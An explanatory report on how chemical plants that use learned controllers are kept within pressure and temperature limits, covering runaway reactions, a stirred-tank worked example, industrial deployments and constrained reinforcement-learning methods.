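# Keeping AI-controlled chemical plants within pressure and temperature limits

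## How a chemical plant is controlled and where its pressure and temperature limits come from

A chemical plant turns raw materials into products inside closed vessels and pipes, usually hot and often under pressure. Automatic controllers keep the process steady by reading instruments many times a minute and opening or closing valves in response. For most of the industry's history, engineers wrote the rules these controllers follow. Some plants now use a learned controller for part of this work, which either obtained its rule for choosing actions by training on data or simulation, or relies on a trained language model. Changing the controller doesn't change the vessels or the chemistry, so each vessel still has safety limits, which are the maximum pressure and temperature it can be allowed to reach. The plant also still has other equipment that acts when the controller fails to keep a vessel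 within those limits.

### Sensors, valves and regulating loops

A sensor measures one quantity at one place, such as the temperature of the liquid in a tank or the pressure of the gas above it. An actuator, most often a motorised or air-driven valve, changes the flow of feed, steam, cooling water or vented gas. *Control systems*, a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a third element between them, the logic, which may be a computer or a simple relay. Together they form a regulating loop, in which the logic compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value for that loop, and moves the valve to reduce the difference.

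The most common rule for moving the valve adds three terms, which are proportional to the current error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. Engineers call this PID (proportional, integral, derivative) control. The rule is a one-line formula with three adjustable numbers, so an engineer can work out on paper how it will respond to a given disturbance. A large plant has hundreds of such loops, which make up most of its basic control system, the automation that regulates the plant in normal operation.

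Each loop acts only on its own measurement. *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026), a report by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives a minute-by-minute account of a case where this mattered. Reactor 6, a vessel of about 9,500 litres at a plant in Louisville, Kentucky, cooked sugar syrup into caramel colouring. One loop controlled the pressure by opening and closing a vent valve, and another controlled the temperature by sending steam or cooling water through coils. On 12 November 2024 the setpoints were 12 psig (0.8 bar above atmospheric pressure) and 300 °F (149 °C). At 2:39 pm the vent valve closed without a command from the controller. A minute later the pressure loop, as programmed, sent a command to open the valve fully, but it stayed shut. The temperature was still below its setpoint, so the temperature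 loop, also as programmed, kept heating the sealed vessel until 2:47.

### What acts as pressure or temperature rises

Engineers set limits in ascending order, from the operating target through an alarm, a trip and a relief setting to the design limit of the vessel. HSE distinguishes normal operating limits, within which the basic control system operates, from safe operating limits, beyond which a hazard has begun to develop. The gaps between the levels have to be wide enough for each layer of protection to finish acting before the next one starts.

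The alarm comes first, alerting an operator, who may find a stuck valve or switch a control loop to manual. HSE does not normally count alarms as safety systems. Their main use is to reduce the number of demands, or times when a protective function has to act.

If the measurement keeps climbing, it triggers a trip, an automatic action that may cut the feed, shut off the steam or open the cooling fully, and often shuts the unit down. The safety instrumented system carries out the trip. It has its own sensors, logic and valves so that a fault in the basic control system does not disable the protection. A trip should normally stay in effect until a person resets it. An interlock acts earlier by blocking a dangerous action, such as opening a feed valve while the stirrer is off, and releases by itself once the condition clears.

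The relief device acts at a higher pressure than the trip. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc against an opening until the pressure lifts the disc. A rupture disc is a thin membrane that bursts under pressure. Basic devices of both kinds work without electricity, software or a command. The American pressure-vessel code requires the relief setting to be no higher than the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, which is the design limit. That limit is always specified at a particular temperature, because steel weakens as it heats.

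Reactor 6 had a maximum allowable working pressure of 75 psig (5.2 bar) at 355 °F (179 °C), and its rupture disc and relief valve were both set to 75 psig. They opened at 2:54 pm. The pressure dropped briefly, then climbed again faster than before, and at 2:57 the vessel burst. The last readings were 237 psig (16.3 bar) and 385 °F (196 °C). The explosion killed two people in the control room. According to CSB, the relief system would have needed to be four times larger. The designers had copied its size from an older reactor. A relief device protects against the cases it is sized for, and nobody on the site knew that the sugar itself could decompose so violently. Operators could see that the readings were abnormal, but the plant had no alarm for when they crossed a safe operating limit, the point at which its procedures called for evacuation.

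Temperature has no close equivalent of the relief valve. The last resorts against an overheating reaction are cooling it suddenly, adding a chemical inhibitor, or dumping the contents into a quenching liquid (HSE, *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, 2014). These all usually need a sensor, a decision and a working valve, so enforcing a temperature limit depends more on instruments than enforcing a pressure limit does.

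### Why exothermic reactions run away

An exothermic reaction gives off heat, and the reactor must remove that heat as fast as the reaction produces it to keep the temperature steady. As the temperature rises, heat removal increases only linearly, because it depends on the temperature difference between the contents and the coolant, while the reaction rate increases exponentially. HSE's rule of thumb is that the reaction rate, and therefore heat production, doubles with every 10 °C rise. Once the reaction produces heat faster than the reactor removes it, the surplus warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and increases the surplus, a process called thermal runaway.

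Larger reactors are harder to cool because heat production grows with the volume of the mixture, while cooling through the wall grows only with the wall's area. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall produces eight times the heat but has only four times the wall area to remove it. A reaction that stayed under control in the laboratory can therefore run away in production.

The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which drew on 90 accidents, lists cooling system failure as the most frequent cause of runaway reactions. Other causes include wrong mixtures and stopped stirrers. A working cooling system gives no protection if the controller turns it down at the wrong moment, because closing the coolant valve has the same effect on the heat balance as a failed pump.

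Heating a closed vessel can raise its pressure in two ways. First, it increases the liquid's vapour pressure, which is the pressure exerted by the liquid's own vapour. For water this is about 1 bar at 100 °C, nearly 5 bar at 150 °C and more than 15 bar at 200 °C. Second, the reaction can produce gas, which remains after cooling condenses the vapour. CSB's laboratory tests on the Louisville ingredients show both effects. In a closed test cell, the main decomposition began at 243 °F (117 °C), heated the sample by a further 158 °C and raised the pressure to 1,509 psig (104 bar). After the sample had cooled to room temperature, the pressure was still 391 psig (27 bar), mostly from carbon dioxide.

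The decomposition began well below the plant's normal setpoint of 149 °C, so ordinary production ran in the dangerous range and stayed under control only as long as the vent and cooling kept pace.

In other processes, the chemistry sets a sharper limit. An explosion at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, killed four people in December 2007, during the company's 175th batch of a petrol additive (CSB, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction*, 2009). A second, unwanted reaction started above 390 °F (199 °C), only slightly hotter than normal production, according to *Inadequate Reactor Cooling System Likely Culprit in T2 Explosion* in the trade magazine EHS Today. The operator reported a cooling problem at 1:23 pm, and the reactor burst at 1:33.

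Chemists look for such thresholds by heating small samples in a calorimeter that lets almost no heat escape. HSE's guidance on reaction hazards describes using these tests to find how quickly the sample produces heat and gas, whether the pressure could break the vessel, and how long a runaway takes to reach its maximum rate. The time to maximum rate limits how long any protective action can take.

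### A worked example: the cooled stirred tank

The standard teaching model is a continuous stirred-tank reactor (CSTR) with one exothermic reaction. This report uses the version from a textbook by Seborg, Edgar, Mellichamp and Doyle, and the online notebook *Exothermic CSTR* reproduces it in code. The model also appears in research on learned controllers. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same parameters, and *SMPL* (2022), a set of simulated plants for training such controllers, uses nearly the same ones.

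Liquid containing substance A flows into the tank, and the mixture flows out at the same rate. Inside, A turns into product B and releases heat. The stirrer keeps the contents uniform, so two numbers describe the state of the tank: the concentration of A, written c, and the temperature T. A jacket around the tank carries coolant at temperature Tc, which is the only quantity the controller can change. Temperatures are in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).

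| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | flow in and out | 100 L/min |
| V | volume of liquid | 100 L |
| k₀ | rate factor | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per min |
| E/R | temperature sensitivity of the reaction | 8750 K |
| ΔH | heat of reaction | −5 × 10⁴ J/mol |
| ρ | density | 1000 g/L |
| Cp | heat capacity | 0.239 J/(g K) |
| UA | heat transfer to the jacket | 5 × 10⁴ J/(min K) |
| cf | concentration of A in the feed | 1 mol/L |
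| Tf | feed temperature | 350 K |

The reaction rate is k(T) × c, where k(T) = k₀ exp(−E/(RT)). This is the Arrhenius law, the source of the exponential growth. The mass balance counts the A that flows in, flows out and reacts:

dc/dt = (q/V)(cf − c) − k(T) c

The energy balance does the same for heat, expressed as a rate of temperature change. Its three terms are the feed, the reaction and the jacket:

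dT/dt = (q/V)(Tf − T) + (−ΔH/(ρCp)) k(T) c + (UA/(VρCp))(Tc − T)

With the values filled in, the energy balance becomes dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209.2 k(T) c + 2.092 (Tc − T), in kelvin per minute. The coefficient 209.2 is the number of kelvin by which the liquid would heat up if one mole of A per litre reacted without cooling.

When the tank is at 350 K (77 °C), the rate constant k is almost exactly 1 per minute. With c at 0.5 mol/L and coolant at 300 K, the reaction heats the tank at 209.2 × 1 × 0.5, or 104.6 K/min, and the jacket cools it at 2.092 × 50, also 104.6 K/min. The feed also arrives at 350 K, so it doesn't change the temperature. The temperature is steady only because two large heat flows cancel. The concentration is steady too, since A enters at a net 0.5 mol/L per minute and reacts at the same rate. In the next table, c and the coolant temperature are fixed and only the tank temperature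 varies.

| Tank temperature | Heating by reaction (K/min) | Net removal by jacket and feed (K/min) | Resulting change (K/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 K | 50.1 | 73.7 | −23.5 |
| 350 K | 104.6 | 104.6 | 0 |
| 360 K | 209.5 | 135.5 | +74.0 |
| 370 K | 404.0 | 166.4 | +237.6 |

Each ten-degree rise in the tank's temperature adds 31 K/min to the rate of cooling but roughly doubles the rate of heating, as in HSE's rule of thumb. The balance at 350 K is therefore unstable. If the temperature drifts up, the tank heats further, and if it drifts down, the reaction fades. The notebook shows this by running the model with the coolant at 290, 300 and 305 K. With the coolant at 290 K, the tank cools towards about 313 K, where only a twentieth of the feed reacts. At 305 K, five degrees warmer than the middle case, the modelled tank goes from 350 K past 370 K in about half a minute. The model includes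 the slowing of the reaction as it uses up reactant, but this comes too late to keep the tank below 370 K.

These speeds are not typical of industry because the textbook heat capacity is about a seventeenth of water's, so the temperature changes far faster than it would in a real tank of watery liquid. Real reactors still pose the same kind of problem.

This example uses a safety limit of 370 K (97 °C) and a coolant range of 280 to 320 K. Bo and colleagues chose tighter bounds, 345 to 355 K for the tank and 285 to 315 K for the coolant. The safety limit is a hard constraint, so T must stay at or below 370 K at every moment of operation, not just on average. The model has no equation for pressure. In a closed tank where the pressure comes only from vapour, each pressure corresponds to one temperature, so a temperature limit can stand in for a pressure limit. If the reaction also produced gas,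 the tank would need a separate pressure limit.

A proportional loop can hold this tank at 350 K. It has to lower the coolant temperature by a little more than 1.1 K for each kelvin the tank is above 350 K, provided the jacket responds at once. If it lowers the coolant by 2 K per kelvin, the coolant reaches its minimum of 280 K when the tank reaches 360 K, and the loop cannot increase the cooling any further. If c is still 0.5 mol/L at that point, the tank temperature keeps rising at 32 K/min, so a tank can be below its temperature limit when the loop can no longer keep it there.

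### Model predictive control and reinforcement learning

Whereas a PID loop reacts to errors that have already appeared, model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead using a model of the process, such as the two balances above. At each step, the computer uses the model and the latest measurements to predict the effect of a sequence of future coolant temperatures. Among the sequences that satisfy T ≤ 370 and 280 ≤ Tc ≤ 320 throughout, it searches for the one that minimizes an objective, such as the sum of (T − 350)² over the next few minutes. It applies only the first move, then measures again and repeats the calculation at the next step, so fresh measurements keep correcting the plan. In many plants, MPC sits above the PID loops and adjusts their setpoints. MPC is attractive for safety because the limits are explicit conditions in the calculation, although the plan is only as good as the model.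 Bo and colleagues note that the computation can become heavy for large systems.

Reinforcement learning does most of that computation in advance, during training. The state is the information about the process at a given moment, here c and T. The action is what the controller changes, here Tc. The reward is a number that scores each step, and an engineer might define it to be high near 350 K and very low above 370 K. The policy is the mapping from states to actions. Training starts with a poor policy. The algorithm repeatedly runs the policy, records the rewards, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected total of future rewards. Because the early attempts are bad, training normally takes place in a simulator. Bo and colleagues trained each policy on 10,000 simulated runs of 200 steps. At one step every six seconds, that is about 139 days of plant time.

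Training produces a fixed function, usually a neural network. Given the plant's measurements, it returns an action almost at once, with no optimisation to solve. In that respect a trained policy resembles a PID rule more than it resembles MPC, but nobody can read it like a PID rule, because its behaviour is spread over thousands of weights or more, and no single weight represents 370 K. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't represent the limit separately either. The limit affects the policy only through the rewards received in training. Bo and colleagues add that training works by sampling, so it cannot cover every situation the reactor may meet. In a state far from any it met in training, the network still returns a coolant temperature, but the training gives no assurance that this temperature is safe.

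## What learned controllers are allowed to move in working plants

A bad output from a learned controller can harm a plant only through the equipment that engineers let it operate. When they connect the controller to the basic control system, they decide which valves or setpoints it may change, how far and how fast it may change them, and how it can be switched off. The same trained network could therefore run a reactor at one plant and only display its outputs on a screen at another.

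### Advice, setpoints and direct valve control

Learned controllers with the least authority only advise operators. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals company, uses learned models this way at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (Evonik, 2026) describes how engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. In 1-butene production, a dashboard now shows operators which operating mode would use the least energy, and they decide whether to adopt it. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

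When a learned controller is allowed to change setpoints, it enters the target itself and a PID loop still moves the valve. *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, includes a vendor's description of learned agents that produce new setpoints every few minutes. Between updates, the PID loop keeps correcting for disturbances, and if the agent stops responding, the loop can keep holding the last setpoint it received.

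Direct valve control removes that loop. The controller sets the valve position itself, as an operator does after switching a loop to manual, and nothing corrects the valve between commands. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese automation company behind several deployments below, lists this separately from using AI to enter setpoints or propose them to operators.

A controller that moves valves directly isn't always more dangerous than one that only changes setpoints. A wrong setpoint on a reactor close to runaway could do far more damage than a wrong valve position on a water tank.

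### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The most fully described case of direct valve control is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant from JSR in April 2022, uses the column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The other hydrocarbons in the mixture boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so separating them requires a lot of heat and a steady liquid level. The plant uses as much waste heat as it can, along with steam. Rain or snow can upset the balance by suddenly cooling the air around the column.

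Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. It describes a plant where operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Neither PID loops nor the plant's advanced process control, which uses a process model to adjust the loops' setpoints, had coped with this task. Sakura said the company had looked for this kind of task and did not want to replace automation that already worked.

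The project began in August 2020. Yokogawa built a simulator of the column and trained a policy on it with FKDPP (Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming), a reinforcement-learning algorithm the company had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Engineers then compared the policy's choices with past operating records, including those from periods when something had gone wrong, and later with live data. When they could not explain its behaviour, or saw no clear energy benefit, they retrained it.

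For the next six months the policy only gave advice. Operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. This worked because the column responds slowly, and 15 minutes is long enough to think about a valve position. Nobody could review commands this way for the stirred tank, which can heat from 350 K to its 370 K limit in about half a minute.

The policy controlled the two valves from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days, operators never had to take over and the column made no off-specification product. Rule-based limits constrained the policy throughout, and the plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active because ENEOS did not want the AI to be the only safety barrier. The companies have not published the values of the rule-based limits or said whether they apply to the valves' position, how fast they move, or both.

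Operators could also stop the AI and return to conventional control. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. There is time for a phone call on a slow column but not on a fast reactor, where operators need clear instructions not to wait for permission before stopping the controller.

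The AI resumed control after a maintenance shutdown and ran the column for most of the following year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. By the time of Sakura's talk, it had been in routine use for more than four years, and Sakura attributed no problems to the model. In the customer story, the plant's staff said it was accurate to within 5% of the target level and hoped to reach 2%.

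The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use. Yokogawa (2023) defines the baseline in a footnote as the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level under manual control. The figure therefore covers one task on one column, not the whole plant, and the companies have not published the underlying tonnages. It is also weak evidence of how the AI would compare with a well-designed conventional controller, because the plant had none that worked on this task.

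All of this evidence comes from ENEOS, which runs the column, and Yokogawa, which sells the controller and sponsored the Control Global report. It is still easy to believe the basic claim that a trained policy has moved two valves on a working column for years, because ENEOS has little reason to keep a controller that spoils its product.

The policy's safety is much less clear. If serious failures occurred at random at a constant rate, four years without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 0.75 a year, or three every four years. That calculation also assumes the policy never changed. Yokogawa's customer story describes a new version of the model starting work in April 2022, but its 2023 announcement stresses that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant. The companies also haven't reported how often the rule-based limits overrode a command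 or an interlock acted. Without those counts, an outsider can't tell whether the policy would have stayed well within its limits without these safeguards.

The task was also a mild test of pressure and temperature safety. The policy had to hold a level and recover heat, but it did not have to prevent a runaway exothermic reaction.

### What other plants disclose

In 2025 Aramco and Yokogawa began using several FKDPP agents together at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas and steam then drives those gases out of the solution. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reports that the agents were trained on a simulator and then given direct control in three phases. In early results the plant used 10–15% less amine and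 steam and about 5% less electricity, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa connected the agents to its CENTUM VP control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would cover them. The announcement does not specify which valves the agents move, how far or how fast, or who can stop them.

Borouge, a plastics producer, has disclosed even less about its trial with Honeywell at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Its January announcement, *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), described a completed proof of concept in live production. It reported only potential gains, such as efficiency improvements of "up to 20%", and gave no measured before-and-after figures. In June Honeywell (2026) launched the product behind the trial, Experion Cognition, which makes recommendations and automated decisions. Honeywell did not specify which decisions are automatic,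 which variables they affect or what limits apply.

The missing details matter more at Ruwais than at Yokkaichi because Honeywell designed Experion Cognition to detect and resolve abnormal situations, when a process is most likely to be close to a limit. The Yokkaichi policy took over a routine task. In pilots, Experion Cognition made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. That would help an operator with a slow disturbance, but the average doesn't show how much warning the fastest ones would allow. Honeywell also expects the product to let each operator take on more responsibilities and to help less experienced people run plants. Both changes would make it harder for operators to notice a bad automated decision.

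Two units at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery show that direct control can extend well beyond two valves. Preferred Networks (2023), the Tokyo company that developed the AI with ENEOS, reports that a system has run a butadiene extraction unit, separate from the Yokkaichi column, since January 2023. It monitors 13 quantities, including temperature and pressure. A second system has run the refinery's crude oil distillation unit since January 2024 and keeps 24 quantities steady even when the refinery switches to a different crude, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both as in regular operation.

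| Plant and process | What the controller moves | What the companies' accounts disclose about limits |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene purification | 2 valves | Rule-based limits, active alarms and interlocks, operator stop; no values |
| Kawasaki, butadiene extraction | 9 valves | Nothing |
| Kawasaki, crude oil distillation | 13 valves | Nothing |
| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Not specified | Use of the existing control system's safety functions; no values |
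| Ruwais, petrochemicals | Not specified | Nothing |

Some learned controllers are used on hazardous reactions. The American company Imubit sells one that combines a neural network with reinforcement learning. Imubit's *AI Process Optimization* advertises its use on a hydrocracker, where it directly adjusts key variables within "safe control limits". A hydrocracker breaks up heavy oil with hydrogen at high pressure, and the reaction gives off heat and can run away. Imubit's marketing does not explain how those limits were chosen or what happens when the process reaches one.

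Direct control by a learned policy is also becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control and has been on sale since 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, adds that the policy runs as a block inside the same field controller as the PID loops and operators follow it on their usual screens. If so, the policy is part of the basic control system, and a fault in the field controller could disable both the policy and the PID loops.

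### Range and rate limits

The simplest hard constraint on a learned controller applies to its commands. A range limit sets the lowest and highest value the controller may send, and a rate limit sets how far the value may move in one step. For the stirred tank, with Tc(k) as the coolant temperature at step k, they are:

280 ≤ Tc(k) ≤ 320

|Tc(k) − Tc(k−1)| ≤ 2

The 2 K in the second line is illustrative. With one step every six seconds, it lets the coolant change by up to 20 K a minute. A short program between the policy and the plant replaces each value the policy outputs with the nearest one that satisfies both conditions. If the coolant is at 300 K and the policy outputs 315 K, the plant receives 302 K. If the policy keeps outputting 315 K, the coolant gets there after eight steps, or 48 seconds, which leaves a little time for an operator or an alarm to respond. If the policy keeps outputting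 340 K, the coolant stops at its 320 K limit.

This guarantee needs no model of the reactor or knowledge of how the policy works, so it holds even for an untrained network. It does require that the policy can reach the valve only through the program, and that the program rejects missing or non-numeric values, which can pass a simple comparison. It also covers only the command, not the valve's movement. In the Louisville explosion, the controller commanded the vent valve to open fully, but the valve stayed shut.

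Limiting the coolant temperature does not guarantee that the tank stays within its own limits, even when the equipment carries out every command exactly. Suppose the tank is at 360 K with 0.5 mol/L of A, and the policy asks for coolant at 300 K. That command is in the middle of its range, and it breaks no rate limit if the coolant is already at 300 K. But the reaction releases heat faster than the coolant removes it, so the tank temperature rises at about 74 K/min. The rise speeds up as the tank gets hotter, and in the model the tank passes 370 K after about five seconds, before the next control step.

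At 350 K and the same concentration, the same command would have held the tank steady. Whether 300 K is a safe coolant temperature depends on the state of the tank, which a fixed range does not take into account.

Narrowing the coolant's allowed range, say to 295 to 305 K, doesn't solve the problem. Coolant at 305 K can still take the tank from 350 K past its limit, and the new minimum removes cooling that the tank may need. A proportional loop that lowers the coolant by 2 K for each kelvin the tank is above 350 K would be unable to lower it further once the tank reached 352.5 K, instead of 360 K.

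Rate limits involve a similar trade-off, because they slow corrective moves as much as mistaken ones. At 2 K per step, the coolant needs a minute to go from 300 K to 280 K. Engineers could better protect an upper temperature limit by letting the coolant cool quickly but warm slowly. But overcooling is also risky, because the reaction slows in a cold tank and unreacted A builds up, which can react and release heat if the tank warms again.

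Limiting the range of the command can be enough when the process cannot run away. Without the reaction, the tank's energy balance is dT/dt = (350 − T) + 2.092 (Tc − T). If the coolant is at 320 K or below, both terms are negative whenever the tank is hotter than 350 K. A tank that starts below 370 K therefore stays below it, whatever coolant temperature the policy chooses within that range.

Limiting a valve's range protects a liquid level, like the one at Yokkaichi, less effectively than it protects the tank without a reaction. A valve that stays slightly too far open can eventually fill or empty a vessel without leaving its permitted range. On a slow column, though, alarms, interlocks and operators have more time to act before that happens.

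## Hard constraints compared with penalties, averages and probabilities

Limits on the coolant command cannot by themselves keep the stirred tank below 370 K, so the requirement has to apply to the tank temperature. Researchers write this requirement in four main ways, three of which allow the temperature to exceed 370 K some of the time. A claim that a learned controller "satisfies its constraints" can refer to any of the four.

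### Four ways to write "stay below 370 K"

Let T(k) be the tank temperature at control step k, and r(k) the reward for that step. A run has 200 steps, as in the training runs of Bo and colleagues, and lasts 20 minutes at six seconds a step. Let v(k) equal 1 if T(k) is above 370 K and 0 otherwise, so the sum of v(k) over a run is the number of steps above the limit. E[ ] is the average over all runs that random disturbances could produce, and P( ) is a probability.

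| Type of statement | What training looks for |
|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | The policy with the highest E[sum of r(k) − β v(k)] |
| Bound on the average | The highest E[sum of r(k)] for which E[sum of v(k)] ≤ κ |
| Joint probability over a run | The highest E[sum of r(k)] for which P(T(k) ≤ 370 at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − α |
| Condition at every step | The highest E[sum of r(k)] for which T(k) ≤ 370 at every step of every run |

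The engineer chooses β, the penalty for each step above the limit, κ, the highest average number of such steps allowed per run, or α, the highest allowed probability that a run breaks the limit at least once. The second row is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. The constrained version also keeps a second running total, besides the reward, and limits its average.

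Two hypothetical policies show how the statements differ. Policy A goes above 370 K for one step in every run. Policy B stays below 370 K in 99 runs out of 100 and spends 100 steps above it in the other. Both average one step above 370 K per run, so both satisfy a bound of κ = 1 and receive the same penalty. Only B meets a joint probability requirement of 99%, although its one bad run may be a full runaway and A's excursions may be a fraction of a degree. Neither policy satisfies the hard constraint, which requires the temperature to stay within the limit at every step.

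Engineers also have to specify whether a probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write their general problem with a separate probability for each time step. If the tank stayed below its limit with 99% probability at each of 200 independent steps, only 13% of runs would be free of violations. To guarantee 99% for the whole run, engineers can use Boole's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances. They would divide the 1% allowance equally among the 200 steps, which leaves 0.005% for each. This is usually stricter than necessary, because a hot tank tends to stay hot, so violations are concentrated in a few runs.

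Even the last row of the table is not a hard constraint if it covers only the control steps. A hot tank can exceed 370 K between steps, so the controller needs shorter steps or a margin for temperature rises between them.

### Safety during training and after deployment

In their survey, Bloor and colleagues sort safety requirements by type and by phase. Statistical safety means that the constraints hold on average, and hard safety means that they hold at every time step. Either can apply during training, while the policy is still exploring, or after deployment. According to the survey, process applications typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained reinforcement learning mainly offers statistical safety for the finished policy.

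The phases differ because a policy learns by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) warns that unrestricted exploration can end in thermal runaway. A runaway in a simulator uses some computing time and helps the training algorithm learn what to avoid, but on a plant it could burst the vessel.

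Training in a simulator and then freezing the policy avoids this problem. Pan and colleagues instead propose training on a model first and then letting the policy keep learning on the real plant, so that it can adapt to differences between the two. But each update produces a new policy that the earlier tests did not cover.

### A penalty sets a price

Suppose running the tank close to its limit adds 1 unit of reward per run and a violation subtracts 100. If the probability of a violation is p, running close to the limit adds 1 − 100p units on average, which is positive whenever p is below 1%. At p = 0.5%, a thousand runs gain 1,000 units and lose about 500 for five violations. A policy that breaks the limit five times therefore scores higher than one that never does, and a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers this threshold from 1%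 to 0.01%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

Another problem with very large penalties is that they affect training only if violations occur during it. If a violation happens in one run out of 100,000, then 10,000 training runs have only about a 10% chance of including one. If they include none, a penalty of 100 and a penalty of a million produce the same training data.

Many designers instead use a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, such as β × max(0, T(k) − 370). The algorithm then learns that 371 K is better than 380 K, but small violations incur only small penalties. Bloor and colleagues note that good values of β are hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee that the limit will always be met.

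### An average with an adjustable price

In a constrained Markov decision process, the engineer sets the permitted average and the algorithm finds the price. The usual method combines reward and constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L = E[sum of r(k)] − λ (E[sum of v(k)] − κ)

The multiplier λ, which cannot be negative, is the penalty for each step above the limit. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ. If the allowed average κ is 0.5 steps above the limit and the latest runs average 2, the average is 1.5 too high and λ rises. If the average drops below 0.5, λ falls. Because λ rises only after the policy has broken the limit during training, this method cannot guarantee that the policy stays within the limit while it learns, though this is only one of the reasons.

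Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) object in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* that constraints satisfied on average are, very loosely speaking, violated half the time. This is fair if the constraint limits the average temperature, because a tank that averages 370 K with symmetrical scatter is above 370 K half the time. It is too harsh if the constraint limits the average number of violations, because an average of 0.01 violating steps per run means that at most 1% of runs contain a violation.

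A strict enough constraint on the average can therefore imply a constraint on the joint probability. Many formulations weaken this link by discounting, which gives later steps less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 200 counts 13% as much as one at the start, though it does the vessel just as much harm. Setting κ to zero would in principle forbid violations, but a finite number of simulated runs cannot show whether the probability is zero or one in a million.

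### Chance-constrained policy optimisation

Petsagkourakis and colleagues aim directly at the joint probability. Their method trains the policy against a limit that is stricter than the real one. The difference is called a backoff, written b(k), and the tightened limit is T(k) + b(k) ≤ 370. Applied to the stirred tank, the procedure would be:

1. Train a policy with no backoff.
2. Simulate many runs with random disturbances and measure how widely the temperature scatters at each step. If the average is 366 K and 99% of runs are below 371 K, the initial backoff for that step is 5 K.
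3. Multiply the backoffs by a trial factor, retrain the policy against the tightened limit and simulate it again.
4. Count the runs that stay within the real limit at every step, and calculate a lower confidence bound on the true probability of doing so.
5. Raise the factor if the bound is below the target. Lower it if the bound is well above, since an unnecessarily large backoff costs production. Repeat from step 3 until the two nearly match.

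To choose each new factor, the algorithm fits a statistical model to the factors it has already tried and picks the most promising value. The search took no more than 13 rounds in the paper's examples. Training still penalizes violations of the tightened limit, but the assurance comes from the count in step 4, so it doesn't depend on the size of the penalty.

The lower confidence bound allows for luck in the simulations. At 99% confidence, it is the true probability at which a result at least this good would occur 1% of the time. If all 1,000 runs stay within the limit, the bound p satisfies p¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.01, so p is about 99.5%. Two runs outside the limit would still support a claim of 99%, but three would put the bound just below that.

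This bound strictly applies to a policy chosen before the simulations, so the procedure's repeated testing weakens it. If the algorithm tests 13 inadequate policies and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can approach 13%. Testing the final policy on a fresh set of simulations would solve the problem.

### What the batch studies found

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the inflow of nitrate, and had to keep both the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass below set limits. They trained one version using the process equations with uncertain parameters, and another using a model learned from only eight simulated batches. Pan and colleagues tested a related method, in which a neural network predicts the worst violation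 that could follow from each action, on the same bioreactor and on a chemical reactor.

| Study and process | Target | Runs within all limits, no backoff | With backoff | Product lost to the backoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor, known equations | 99% | 51% | 100% | 2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, bioreactor, learned model | 95% | 24% | 97% | 11% |
| Pan and colleagues, bioreactor | 99% | 18% | 99% | 2% |
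| Pan and colleagues, chemical reactor | 90% | 56% | 91% | 22% |

The policies without backoffs in the first two rows had already been trained with a penalty that applied at the real limit. Their results show how little a penalty can achieve when the most productive operation is right at the limit and the process varies at random.

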